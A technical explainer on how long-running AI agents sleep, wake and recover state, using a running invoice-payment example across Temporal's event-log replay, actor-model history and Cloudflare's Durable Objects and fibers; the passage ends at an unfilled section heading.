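# How long-running AI agents sleep, wake and recover their state

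## What a sleeping agent has to keep, and the older ideas behind it

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop. The program, or harness, sends the model a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model's reply either finishes the task or requests an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. If it requests an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything that should influence its next reply has to be in the text of the next call. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

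A two-minute task can run in one process that keeps everything in memory. Longer tasks consist mostly of waiting. *What is an Agent Runtime?* (2026), a page from Restate, which makes software for running agents, lists the usual things to wait for: a person's approval, a webhook (a message that another service sends when something happens), another agent, or a scheduled event. Slow tools can also cause waits.

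An agent that handles invoices might read a $500 invoice, ask a manager for approval, sleep for three days, pay the invoice, and file the receipt. If its model and tool calls take two minutes in total, the agent works for less than 0.05 per cent of the three days. Keeping a process alive while it waits wastes computing capacity, and a software update or server crash could end the process before the manager answers. Designers therefore let the process end, then start a new one when there is work to do.

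"Sleep" is a slightly misleading word, because no part of the agent is running, even at a low level, between the request for approval and the answer. The agent's data is stored, and another program waits for a message or a timer, then wakes the agent by starting a process. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, defines its subject by "persistence, not literal continuous execution". By this definition, an agent that runs once a day from stored state is always on, but a program that runs continuously and resets itself after every request is not.

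Something also has to determine when the agent wakes. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that operate over weeks, compares two arrangements. In one, the model calls a sleep tool with a duration, and the loop continues when that time has passed. In the other, the model writes a small watcher program, which can use the agent's tools and returns control to the model when it exits. The invoice agent could sleep for three days, or it could start a watcher that checks for the manager's answer and exits as soon as it finds one.

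### What has to survive the three days

The invoice agent's state is more than its conversation.

| Kind of state | In the invoice agent | When the process ends |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The invoice text, the model's replies, tool results | Gone, unless the harness wrote it to storage |
| Position in the task | Approval requested, no answer yet, payment comes next | Gone, unless the harness saved it |
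| Files and processes | A downloaded PDF; a script that compares it with the purchase order | Files last as long as the disk they are on; running scripts usually stop with their container |
| Pending timers | "Wake in three days" | A timer inside the process disappears; one in an outside scheduler still fires |
| Permissions and credentials | The manager's approval; a token for the bank's payment service | The copy in memory goes; the bank still honours the token until it expires or someone revokes it |
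| Effects already made | The email to the manager; later, the $500 | Unchanged |

Toward the bottom of the table the danger reverses. With a conversation, the worry is that it disappears. With a payment, the worry is that it stays while the agent's record of it disappears. A credential has a similar problem, since it can outlast the consent behind it. Ding and colleagues go so far as to exclude payments, messages and deleted files from an agent's internal state. They class these as external commitments, which the agent does not own once it has made them, but which must stay traceable to the records that authorised them. Researchers have given this end of the table little attention: of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 27 with rolling it back. (The survey's corpus leans on preprints and makes no claim to be exhaustive, so the figures describe research and not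 deployed products.)

How much state an agent loses also depends on what ended. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, sorts state into three tiers. Process memory, which holds the context window, disappears when the process exits. Environment variables, the short named settings a process passes to the processes it starts, can carry a progress marker or a compressed summary to a successor. The filesystem is the only tier that fully outlasts the process.

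Most deployed agents run in containers, which are packaged programs, each with its own filesystem, that a platform such as Docker starts and stops. Restarting a container clears the process memory but keeps the files. Replacing it, as a routine software update does, also discards the files, except those on a volume, which is separate storage that the operator has attached. An agent that keeps its state in the container's own filesystem can therefore pass a crash test and still lose that state at the next update.

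Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems built on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, to measure how often this goes wrong. Of these systems, 265 need to keep state from one request to the next. When restarted, 99 of the 265 (37.4%) lose a conversation, a paused run or a memory that they need, and 110 (41.5%) do when their container is replaced. Among 56 assessable systems that pause for human input, as the invoice agent does, 23 lose the paused run on a restart. If the invoice agent had this fault, the manager's approval would arrive for a task that no longer exists.

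Some of the causes are small. Of 76 systems that kept their checkpoints in process memory, 16 shipped with a usable database but never connected the agent's state to it. Notice before a shutdown can also be short. LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker by default kills a process ten seconds after the stop signal, and all eight deployments that the researchers could assess on this point had left that default in place.

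These verdicts come mainly from reading code. When Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and triggered the events, 14 of 16 predicted failures occurred, which is good evidence for the method. The other two had been predicted for a single system, whose pre-built image contained safeguards not visible in its repository. The percentages come from public LangGraph projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, and a company with an operations team may well do better.

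An agent also needs a way to resume from its saved state. Of 61 systems that run agents as background tasks, 54 had no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, although 28 of those 54 kept their saved state through a restart. An invoice agent on one of those 28 systems would have a complete record of where it stopped, but no program would start it again.

An agent need not keep everything. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran a coding agent for tens of hours and deliberately discarded its conversation every hour. The experiment first relied on compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary, but after a few hours the agent grew less active and often fell into idle loops. Hourly resets helped. Five minutes before each one, the controlling program told the model to update its memory files, and the next session began from those files. Such notes may be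 enough for open-ended work, but when an agent pays an invoice, they leave it to the model whether to record that the payment was sent.

### A payment request with no reply

Whether the agent can rely on such a line depends on how its messages to the outside world can fail. Engineers describe the possibilities with a few standard terms:

- Under at-most-once delivery, the sender never resends. The agent requests the $500 payment one time, and if the request goes missing the supplier gets nothing.
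- Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats the request until an acknowledgement arrives. The supplier gets the money, possibly twice.
- Exactly-once means that the effect happens one time whatever goes wrong on the way: $500 leaves the account, and no second $500 follows.
- An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. "Mark this invoice as paid" is idempotent and "send $500" is not.

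Nobody would choose the first two if the third were simply available. Suppose the agent sends the payment request and hears nothing. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. The sender can't tell these cases apart, so the harness must do the same thing in both. Resending pays the supplier twice if only the reply was lost, while giving up leaves the supplier unpaid if the request was lost. A longer timeout helps only with slow replies, and more confirmations don't help because the last message in any exchange can also be lost.

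A crash can create the same uncertainty even when the network works perfectly. If the process ends after the bank's reply arrives but before the harness saves it to storage, the next process finds a record of the request but not of the reply.

The bank can make it safe for the agent to send the same payment request twice. The agent attaches an idempotency key to its request, an identifier for this one payment. The bank stores the key with the outcome, and when a request with the same key comes in again, it returns the stored outcome and moves no money. At-least-once delivery plus a receiver that recognises repeats therefore gives an exactly-once effect. This works only if the second attempt carries the same key as the first, so the key must be in storage before the first request goes out, or the harness must be able to recompute it from something that is. The receiver must also support such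 keys. A payment service may accept them, but an ordinary mail server will usually deliver a request for approval twice if the agent sends it twice.

Software that restores agents does not remove this problem on its own. Restate, which has a commercial interest in such software, says on its page that external actions "may still need idempotency protection". In tests by Mastouri and colleagues, two systems on LangGraph's production server resumed and completed their interrupted runs between 10 and 221 seconds later, but they executed the interrupted step a second time. If that step had been a payment without an idempotency key, the supplier could have received $1,000.

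### Where the designs come from

These difficulties all predate language models, and the oldest relevant idea comes from artificial intelligence. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building programs from a single kind of object, the actor, and describing all behaviour as sending messages to actors. Each actor has a scheduler, which determines when it acts on a message. In a later definition, from an abstract that Papers We Love reproduces, an actor has a mail address and can send messages, create other actors, and set the behaviour it will use for the next message. That last ability amounts to a memory, so between messages an actor can be inactive as long as it keeps its address and whatever determines its next response.

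In a conventional actor system, an address still belongs to a running actor. Microsoft's Orleans, a framework for cloud services, removed that requirement. Its actors are called grains, and Bykov, Geller and colleagues (2011) state in *Orleans* that a grain may exist only in durable storage while no requests for it are pending. When a request arrives, the Orleans software picks a server, creates a running instance there and loads the grain's stored state into it. Microsoft dates the first production use, in online services for the Halo games, to 2011.

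Bernstein, Bykov and colleagues (2014), in a second report titled *Orleans*, developed this into the virtual actor. Meiklejohn (2015) reproduces much of their text with comments in *Orleans, Distributed Virtual Actors for Programming and Scalability Comparison*. Bernstein and colleagues compare the virtual actor to virtual memory, where a program can use an address whether or not the data is in physical memory at that moment. A virtual actor always exists in the sense that anyone can send it a message. If it sits idle for a set time, Orleans removes the running instance, and the next message brings it back, perhaps on another server. A directory of running instances rejects a second registration for the same actor, which for an invoice agent would guard against two copies working on one invoice.

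Orleans also has two kinds of alarm. A timer disappears with the instance that created it, while a reminder persists. If a reminder fires when the actor has no running instance, Orleans creates one. The invoice agent needs a reminder for its three-day wait.

The 2014 report claims that an actor "never fails", which is true of its address but not necessarily of its data. In Orleans, the application chooses what to save and how often, so an actor that saves its state once an hour can lose up to an hour of changes when its server crashes. Meiklejohn notes that the number of retries defaults to zero, so the framework doesn't resend failed calls unless the developer asks it to.

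A separate line of research, on rollback recovery, covers how to get the data back. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides the methods into two families. Checkpoint-based methods rely only on saved copies of the state. Log-based methods also log nondeterministic events, whose outcomes the program could not have computed for itself, such as the arrival of a message. Given the same events in the same order, the program goes through the same states again, including states that no checkpoint captured. An agent's harness has to store the model's replies in that log, because it cannot count on getting the same reply by asking again.

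Event sourcing applies a similar principle to ordinary business data. An application stores every change as an event and works out the current state by applying the events in order, as a bank can work out a balance from an account's entries. The invoice's history would list four events, which are received, approval requested, approved and paid. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) places Temporal, a system for running long business processes, in this tradition.

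Current agent systems draw on three basic designs. With replay, the system keeps an event log. After a stop, it reruns the program from the start and takes the results of finished steps from the log. With checkpoints, the system saves copies of selected state as it runs and, after a stop, continues from the latest copy. With addressable objects, each agent has a permanent address. When a message arrives there, the platform starts a process and loads the agent's stored state.

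Most real systems combine these ideas. Log-based recovery used checkpoints from the beginning. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites "Event sourcing for stateful actors", the documentation for the persistence module of Akka, an actor toolkit. Restate replays a journal of finished steps and also offers objects that keep lasting state under a key, such as a user or a session, and handle one update at a time. According to *Four conditions*, Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps each session as an append-only event log, and a call that names the session restarts a failed agent from the last recorded event.

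## How Temporal rebuilds an agent's run from its event log

Temporal recovers interrupted runs by replay. Developers can run agents on it through an integration with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents.

A Temporal program consists of a workflow and activities. The workflow is the control code, which determines the next step, waits for answers and passes results along. Activities are functions that interact with the outside world, for example by calling a model, querying a database or sending an email. According to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent loop runs in the workflow and every model call becomes an activity. The developer writes ordinary Agents SDK code, and the integration reroutes the model calls.

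A tool runs as an activity if the developer wraps it as one. A plain function tool runs inside the workflow, and tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, run on OpenAI's servers during the model call. The invoice agent's payment tool has to be an activity, because workflow code runs again at every replay and a payment made directly from it could be sent again each time.

The Temporal Service stores the logs and hands out tasks. The developer's code runs only in workers, which are processes the developer operates. Workers fetch tasks from a task queue, so any worker with the right code can take a run's next task. In a workflow task, the worker runs the control code until that code has to wait. The worker then sends the Service a list of commands, such as "schedule this activity" or "start a timer", and the Service acts on them and records events.

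A run can wait a long time for a Signal, which is a message sent to that run from outside, or for a durable timer. The Service keeps the timers, so they continue when no worker is running.

Temporal's *Events and Event History* also describes timeouts for activities. The start-to-close timeout limits a single attempt, and when it expires, the Service schedules a retry. The schedule-to-close timeout limits the whole activity, including retries. If it expires, the Service records a timeout and the control code must handle the failure.

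### The invoice agent's log

Suppose the developer writes the approval request as a function in the workflow. It starts an activity that emails the manager, sets a seven-day timer as a deadline, and waits for a Signal or for the timer, whichever comes first. The manager answers on the third day. Leaving out the events that mark the start and end of each workflow task, the log up to the approval would look like this:

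| No. | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WorkflowExecutionStarted | The invoice text, as the run's input |
| 2 | ActivityTaskScheduled | Model call, with the instructions and the invoice |
| 3 | ActivityTaskStarted | |
| 4 | ActivityTaskCompleted | The model's reply: request approval for $500 |
| 5 | ActivityTaskScheduled | Email to the manager |
| 6 | ActivityTaskStarted | |
| 7 | ActivityTaskCompleted | The mail server accepted the email |
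| 8 | TimerStarted | Seven days |
| 9 | WorkflowExecutionSignaled | The manager's answer: approved |

On the second day, after event 8, the worker's machine fails. This has no effect on the run. Jones (2026) points out in *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes* that the worker has already evicted an idle workflow from its memory.

When the manager answers, the Service appends event 9 and puts a workflow task in the queue. A worker on another machine takes the task, fetches the log and starts the workflow function from the top. The steps below apply the procedure in Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* to the invoice agent:

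1. The worker passes the function the invoice text from event 1.
2. The agent loop prepares its first model call, which produces a command to schedule an activity. The worker compares the command with event 2. They match, so it doesn't send the command, and it gives the loop the reply stored in event 4. No request goes to OpenAI.
3. The loop finds an approval request in that reply and runs the approval function. The email command matches event 5, and the function receives the stored result from event 7. The manager gets no second email.
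4. The timer command matches event 8. The original timer is still counting in the Service, with four days left.
5. Event 9 supplies the manager's answer, and the wait ends.
6. The loop prepares a second model call, this time with the approval in the conversation. The log has no event for it, so the worker sends the command and OpenAI's model runs.

The second call contains the same content as it would if one process had kept running for three days. Reading the old reply from the log also saves money, but its main purpose is to keep the run consistent. If the harness asked the model again at step 2, the model could choose a different tool or a different amount, and the manager would then have approved a request that is no longer in the agent's record.

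The approval also survives if the new worker crashes while handling the Signal. The Service waits ten seconds by default, records that the workflow task timed out and schedules another. *What is missing in my understanding of determinism and event History*, a thread on Temporal's community forum, shows that the Signal comes before the timed-out task in the log, so the next worker finds it there and applies it.

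Event 9 represents a human decision only if the developer's code gets the answer from a person. The sample approval callback in Temporal's documentation approves every request by default, with a code comment that a real application should ask a person. Temporal also has a pre-release feature, which operators have to switch on, that adds the sender's identity to each event. The Service takes the identity from the authenticated caller, so client code can't forge it, and an auditor could check that the manager's account sent the approval.

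### A crash in the middle of an activity

A crash during an activity is harder to recover from because the log doesn't show whether the activity has already run. The Service writes ActivityTaskScheduled when the workflow requests the activity, but Temporal notes that the Service writes ActivityTaskStarted only together with the outcome. Until then, even through retries, ActivityTaskScheduled is the activity's only event in the log. The log is therefore the same whether no worker has picked the activity up yet or a worker finished it and died before reporting.

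After the start-to-close timeout, which is 60 seconds by default for model calls, the Service schedules a retry and a worker runs the activity function again from its beginning. Activities with a recorded result do not run again. The cost of the repeat depends on what the function does:

- A repeated model call costs money again and may produce a different reply. The run stays consistent, since the first reply never reached the log, but a person watching the output live could see part of one answer followed by the whole of another.
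- If the model call included tools that OpenAI hosts, those tools may run again too. A hosted tool that changes something outside the agent is thus riskier than a hosted search.
- A repeated email activity may send the manager a second request.
- An activity that pays the invoice and then files the receipt repeats both if the worker dies between them. With two activities, a crash during filing repeats only the filing.

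If a crash happens during the payment itself, Temporal's log can't show whether the payment went through, because that information is at the bank. Idempotency keys are meant to deal with this uncertainty.

Some state is not in the log. An agent may use tools from an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools through a common protocol, and some of these servers keep state from earlier calls in a session. Temporal can keep a connection to such a server open throughout a run, but if the connection breaks, that state is lost. The integration then raises an error, and the developer's code has to rebuild the session.

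### A worker that only looked dead

A timeout means only that the Service received no report in time. The worker may have crashed, or it may have lost its network connection for a minute. If the Service gives the task to a second worker and the first one then reconnects, both are processing the same run, and both will try to report.

One remedy is to number the attempts. The store gives the first worker attempt 1 and, after the timeout, gives the second worker attempt 2. From then on, it rejects any result labelled 1.

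Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021), in *Durable Functions*, analyse a different rule, which compares states. Durable Functions is a Microsoft system with the same division of labour as Temporal: deterministic control code, which Microsoft calls an orchestration, starts activities and waits for them. In their model, a storage system keeps a state and a queue of unprocessed messages for each run. A worker reads both, runs the code until it finishes or has to wait, and then sends storage one message:

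commit(*κ*, *g*_in, *x*_pre, *x*_post, *g*_out)

Here *κ* identifies the run. The worker started from state *x*_pre, processed the messages *g*_in, arrived at state *x*_post and produced the new messages *g*_out. Storage accepts the commit only if the run is still in state *x*_pre and *g*_in is still in its queue. It then replaces the state, removes the processed messages and delivers the new ones in one indivisible step. Messages that arrived in the meantime stay in the queue.

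Suppose workers A and B both start from "waiting for approval", with the manager's answer in the queue. B commits first, which changes the state. When A's commit arrives, *x*_pre no longer matches, so storage rejects it. Under this rule, storage accepts the first commit, whichever worker sends it. With numbered attempts, storage would reject A's result even if B were still working.

Burckhardt and colleagues use the rule to prove that crashes and duplicate workers leave no visible trace in the state of runs or in the messages between them. They define an ideal system in which nothing fails and every step happens exactly once, then show that whatever the system with unreliable workers does, the ideal system could have done too.

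The proof covers only what happens inside the system. Burckhardt and colleagues left calls to external services out of the model with unreliable workers, because a duplicate call is visible from outside and would need a different guarantee. For example, a worker may already have called a bank when storage rejects its commit.

Restate also treats the server's record as authoritative. A Temporal worker fetches tasks from a queue, whereas Restate's server opens a connection to the developer's service and sends it the work. According to Restate's *Request lifecycle*, the server first stores the request and creates a journal for it. The service then reports its steps over the connection as it runs. In Restate's *The anatomy of a durable execution stack from first principles*, the server's view of that journal is the ground truth, and the server may cancel, reset or retry an execution. The server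 also shuts out superseded writers, which engineers call fencing.

The server can also run as a cluster, so one of its machines might also look dead and then come back. Restate appoints a leader for each partition of the data, for a numbered period called an epoch. When a leader fails its health checks, the cluster revokes its epoch and appoints another. According to Restate, an operation takes effect once the leader has appended it to a replicated log and a quorum (enough of the machines that hold copies) has acknowledged it. A former leader that is still running should not get that acknowledgement, because its epoch is out of date.

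### Why the control code has to be deterministic

Replay works only if the workflow code produces the same commands in the same order as it did the first time. Temporal calls a workflow deterministic if this holds for every execution with the same input. The code around the model must meet this requirement, but the model's replies can vary because activities obtain them and replay uses the replies recorded in the log.

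Suppose the invoice agent's control code reads the computer's clock, then emails the manager immediately if it's before 5 p.m. or starts a timer until morning if it's later. The original run is at 4 p.m., so the log contains an email activity. When a worker replays the run at 6 p.m., the code takes the other branch and produces a timer command where the log has the email. Temporal stops the replay with a non-determinism error because it can't match later events to commands.

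Developers avoid this by moving anything unpredictable into an activity or by using special functions for common cases. Durable Functions, for instance, has its own functions for getting the current time and creating a random identifier, which return the same values on replay.

By default, Temporal treats a non-determinism error as a temporary failure of the workflow task and retries the task indefinitely. If a developer corrects the code and restarts the workers, the run continues. Until then, the approved invoice stays unpaid. Because the run still counts as open, someone has to monitor for failed tasks to notice the problem.

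Burckhardt and colleagues also prove that storing a history is equivalent to storing the state itself. The proof depends on a lemma about determinism: if a history *h* replays to state *x* and to state *x′*, then *x* = *x′*. They prove the lemma for the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical language in which every program behaves predictably. In Python or JavaScript, the equivalence is guaranteed only as long as the programmer follows the rules that keep replay deterministic.

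### When the log grows too long

Temporal doesn't limit how long a run can last, but it limits the size of the log. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* gives a maximum of 51,200 events or 50 MB, with warnings starting at 10,240 events or 10 MB. A run ends if its log exceeds the maximum, or if it receives more than 10,000 Signals or 2,000 Updates (messages that return an answer to their sender). By default, a run can have at most 2,000 unfinished activities at once. Companies that host Temporal themselves can change the limits on size, event count and unfinished operations.

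For agents, 50 MB is probably the tighter limit, because the log stores the arguments of every activity, and the main argument of a model call is the conversation so far. If a conversation grows by 5 KB per model call and the log records all of it each time, then *n* calls take up about 5 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 KB. That reaches 10 MB after about 63 calls and 50 MB after about 141. By then the run would have produced fewer than 2,000 events, even with a tool call after each model call and the workflow tasks in between.

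Temporal's Continue-As-New command closes a workflow's current run and starts a new one with an empty log, passing along the state the developer selects. In Temporal's customer service sample, that state includes the conversation and the name of the current agent. Before switching runs, the sample's code waits for Temporal to suggest starting a new one and finishes handling incoming messages so that none are lost.

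The new run starts with an empty log but keeps the full conversation. In the example above, it would start with 700 KB of conversation, and its log would reach 50 MB after about 60 more calls. A developer who wants the agent to run for months therefore also has to shorten the conversation, for instance by compaction, after which the model works from a summary.

Starting a fresh run with Continue-As-New also splits the workflow's history across runs. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* lists a months-long compliance audit as a workflow that can't use Continue-As-New because it needs its full history. A company that wants one unbroken record of who approved which payment has the same problem.

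### What can change while the agent sleeps

A company can deploy new code several times in three days. When the invoice agent wakes, a worker replays the old log against whatever code that worker has.

Jones shows the effect with a small research agent that uses simulated model calls. It makes a plan, carries out three research steps and then waits for a Signal before writing a summary. While the agent waits, he deploys a version that checks the facts after every step, then sends the Signal. The replay matches the log through the plan and the first step. The new code then tries to run a fact check, but the next event in the log is the second research step, so Temporal reports a non-determinism error. The error appears only when the agent wakes, so a company with a sleeping invoice agent might discover days later that a deployment broke it. Developers can check for such errors before a deployment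 with Temporal's Replayer, which runs new code against the logs of existing runs.

One way to deal with a change like this is a reset, which starts a new run from a copy of the log up to a chosen point. The new run loses everything after that point, so the agent has to repeat the later model calls, which costs money again. For the invoice agent, a reset to a point before event 5 would also send the manager another email. Another way is patching, which keeps both versions of the control flow in the code, with a branch that sends old runs through the old version and new runs through the new one. Patching preserves the work, but the branches have to stay until the last old run has finished.

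The third way is pinning, part of a feature called Worker Versioning. Chavis (2026) announced the feature's general release in March 2026 in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*. All of a pinned run's workflow tasks go to workers with the build it started on, and new runs go to the newest build. When Jones repeats his deployment with pinning, the old run finishes on the old worker without an error. The alternative setting, auto-upgrade, moves a run to new code as the company rolls it out, so the developer has to keep the code compatible with old logs.

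Pinning requires a company to keep workers running for each build until the last run pinned to that build closes. If a pinned agent never finished, the company would have to keep workers for its build forever. According to Temporal's *Announcing Worker Versioning Public Preview*, a company that deploys twice in quick succession, or ships a bug, can easily need three or more builds at once.

For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends pinning each run and changing to new code at Continue-As-New, when no old log needs replaying. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes this option as experimental and in public preview. The new code must be able to read the state that the old code passes on, or the new run may fail on its first task. A sleeping workflow executes nothing, so it cannot check for a newer build. Jones therefore adds a Signal that only wakes the run, and suggests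 sending it to all long-running workflows after each deployment.

An agent pinned to old code also follows that code's old rules. Suppose that, on the second day, the company adds a check to its control code so that payments above $400 need two approvals. New runs follow the rule, but the sleeping agent is still on the previous build and pays $500 on one approval. The pinning that protects an agent from a breaking deployment also keeps corrections from reaching it. Operators can override pinning and move runs in progress to new code, but that code must be compatible with the old log. It is safer to enforce a payment limit in the payment service, where it applies to every build.

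Tool definitions can also change during the sleep. Pinning preserves those in the workflow's code, but not those that come from a remote MCP server. Suppose the payment tool takes an amount in dollars before the sleep and in cents afterwards. The first model call after waking would then combine the new tool description with a conversation about "500". The replay would succeed, because the control code still issues the same commands, but the supplier could receive $5 instead of $500.

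Pinning doesn't preserve the model either, because the model runs on its provider's servers. Retiring a model doesn't affect replay, which reads old replies from the log instead of calling the model. But the first new call fails if the pinned code names a model that the provider has withdrawn. Temporal then either retries the call or passes the failure to the control code, depending on the type of error and the retry settings. Developers can reduce this risk by having the activity look up the model's name when it runs, so that an operator can substitute a successor. The successor then continues a conversation that another model conducted, and may interpret the manager's answer or the payment instructions differently. Temporal's non-determinism check would not catch that, because the next command is still a model call.

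### The integration in late 2026, and what replay costs

The core of the Python integration has no preview label in Temporal's documentation, but sandbox support is in pre-release, and streaming of model output and the TypeScript plugin are experimental. Tools that need one long-lived local process, such as the SDK's local shell, don't work with the integration because successive steps of a run may happen on different machines.

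The arguments and results of activities in the log are readable in Temporal's web interface unless developers encrypt them with a payload codec. For this reason, the documentation warns developers not to pass passwords or API keys as arguments to MCP servers. It also restricts the simplest sandbox to local development with trusted prompts, because that sandbox gives the agent's commands access to a copy of the worker's environment variables, which may include the OpenAI key.

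Independent measurements of how much Temporal slows an agent down are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about Durable Functions. *Netherite* (Burckhardt, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2022) compares a new engine for it with the original and reports lower latency and higher throughput, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The researchers were testing their own engine, and none of the figures concern agents. Still, the comparison suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how an engine writes its log. A few database writes per step probably matter little when each model call takes several seconds and the agent waits three days for a manager. Replaying a log of tens of megabytes each time a worker no longer has the run in memory could matter more.

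Replay is also possible without running a separate service. DBOS, a library that developers add to their own program, stores the result of each finished step in a PostgreSQL database. After a crash, it calls the workflow function again and uses the stored results instead of rerunning those steps. The control code must still be deterministic, and a step still runs twice if the crash happens after it finishes but before its result is saved.

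## How Cloudflare's agents sleep and wake when a message arrives

Cloudflare, a company that sells computing on its worldwide network of data centres, offers a JavaScript library called the Agents SDK. The library gives every agent a small database and a permanent name that serves as its address, and runs a process for the agent only when there is work to do. Temporal instead keeps a record of each run and rebuilds the program from it. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* calls its agents "durable identities, not always-on processes" and places the design in the tradition of the actor model.

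Each agent is a Durable Object, Cloudflare's counterpart to the virtual actor in Orleans. Cloudflare's *Agent class internals* describes the SDK as layers on top of the Durable Object class, so the rules for Durable Objects also apply to agents.

### One name, one instance

A Durable Object has its own SQLite database and at most one current instance worldwide. According to Cloudflare's *Rules of Durable Objects*, the same name always gives the same ID, and every request for that ID goes to the same instance. If a developer names the invoice agent "invoice-2041", the manager's approval, a notice from the bank and a question from the accounts department all reach the same agent, and none of the senders needs to know which server it's on.

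The developer has to choose what each named agent covers. With one agent per invoice, thousands of invoices can proceed at the same time. A single agent for the whole company could notice that a supplier has billed twice, but every message would go through one instance. Cloudflare says a Durable Object can handle 500 to 1,000 simple requests per second, or 200 to 500 if each involves complex work such as storage writes. Lumenize's *What I got wrong about Durable Object throughput* reports a consistent figure, a peak of about 410 transactions per second for an application Lumenize builds on Durable Objects.

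Anyone who guesses an agent's name, such as "invoice-2041", could send it a message unless the code in front of the agent checks who sent it. Developers usually put this check in a Worker, a stateless function that receives the request first and passes it on to the agent.

The platform also has to keep an instance unique while replacing it. According to Cloudflare's *Lifecycle of a Durable Object*, new requests go to the new instance, and requests already in progress on the old one may finish unless they touch the object's storage, in which case the platform stops them with an error. Like the fencing in Restate and the commit rule in Durable Functions, this rule protects the database but can't cancel a payment request that the old instance has already sent.

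### From the approval back to sleep

Suppose the invoice agent has emailed the manager a link, saved the status "waiting for approval" and gone to sleep. On the third day the manager clicks the link.

1. The request reaches a Worker, which checks the manager's login and looks up the object named "invoice-2041". The lookup alone wakes nothing. The platform starts the object when the Worker sends it the request.
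2. The platform creates an instance and runs its start-up code.
3. The request handler starts. When it first reads the agent's state, the SDK loads it from SQLite: a $500 invoice, waiting for approval.
4. The handler saves the approval, calls the model, pays the invoice and files the receipt.
5. No further messages arrive, and the platform removes the instance from memory.

An object can hibernate after 10 seconds without a message if its code has no pending timers, unfinished requests or open outbound connections, and if its WebSockets (connections that stay open for messages in both directions) use the platform's hibernation interface. Otherwise it stays in memory until the platform evicts it after 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity. In both cases the object loses what it held in memory and runs its start-up code again at the next message, but a hibernated object keeps its WebSocket clients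 connected.

In Temporal, the function that asked for the approval continues from the line where it was waiting. On Cloudflare, the approval starts a different handler from its first line, because no function is waiting for it. That handler can identify what the approval is for only from the saved status. If the developer forgot to save the status, the agent would still have its name when it woke, but no record of what the manager had approved.

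An HTTP request is one of five ways to wake an agent:

| Wake source | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| HTTP request | The manager clicks the approval link |
| WebSocket connection | An accountant opens a live status page |
| Remote call | Another agent asks whether the invoice is paid |
| Alarm | A reminder is due after 24 hours |
| Email | The manager replies "approved" |

All five lead to the same object and database. The approval link can require a login, but an email handler runs for any message that arrives at its address, so the developer has to verify the sender before treating "approved" as an approval.

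The agent's saved state survives an eviction, along with any other tables in its SQLite database, its schedules and the data it has attached to WebSocket clients. The agent loses ordinary variables, timers in the code, open requests and functions waiting for a result. Cloudflare offers no hook that runs before a shutdown because it can't guarantee it would always run, so developers have to save progress as they go.

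Start-up code can also cause duplicates because it runs at every wake, whereas a long-running program runs it only once. If it contains the line "remind the manager in 24 hours", each wake adds another reminder, so five wakes lead to five emails. Cloudflare's *Agents Changelog* (2026) lists a March 2026 release that added an option to keep only one of any identical schedules. The option is on by default for recurring schedules, but the developer has to turn it on for a one-time delay like this one.

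### Work that takes longer than the idle window

The 70 to 140 seconds are counted from the last incoming message, even if the agent is busy. An agent that waits three minutes for a slow tool could therefore be evicted mid-task. Since June 2026, an open direct TCP connection or outbound WebSocket prevents eviction for up to 15 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Outbound connections keep Durable Objects alive* (2026). This helps when a model streams its reply over such a connection.

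For other work, Cloudflare's *Agents SDK v0.7.0*, released in March 2026, added a function called keepAlive. It sets off an alarm every 30 seconds, which resets the inactivity timer. If the developer's code never switches keepAlive off, the agent never sleeps.

keepAlive only prevents evictions for inactivity. Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers* lists two other causes: code updates and restarts of the platform's software, which happen once or twice a day at unpredictable times, and a 15-minute limit on alarm handlers. If restarts are equally likely at any time of day, a ten-minute task has a chance of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of running into one. That is tolerable for one agent, but a company with 10,000 agents that each do one such task a day should expect 70 to 140 interrupted tasks daily.

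Fibers help agents recover from these interruptions. A fiber is a function that the SDK registers in the agent's database before running it. While running, the function can call `stash` to save its intermediate state, replacing the previous snapshot. The SDK deletes the entry when the function finishes. If the object goes down first, the entry remains, and the SDK passes the last snapshot to a recovery function when the object next starts. A saved alarm starts the object if no message does.

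According to Cloudflare's documentation, a fiber's original function is gone after an eviction, and the recovery function has only the fiber's name, its snapshot and a few details such as the start time. This contradicts InfoQ's (2026) report that a fiber can checkpoint its own instruction pointer, which would let it resume from the exact line it had reached.

For the invoice agent, the payment fiber could work like this:

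1. Stash "paying", with the idempotency key for this payment.
2. Send the payment request to the bank.
3. Stash "paid", with the bank's reference number.
4. File the receipt.

If the recovery function finds "paid", it only has to file the receipt. If it finds "paying", the bank may or may not have moved the money, so the function should send the request again with the same key. If it finds no snapshot, the fiber never reached the payment and can start over.

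The order of the first two steps matters, and the platform helps to enforce it. Lumenize describes an "output gate" that holds back an object's outgoing messages until its earlier writes are on disk on several machines, so the request to the bank shouldn't leave before the key is in storage.

### Recovery that the developer writes

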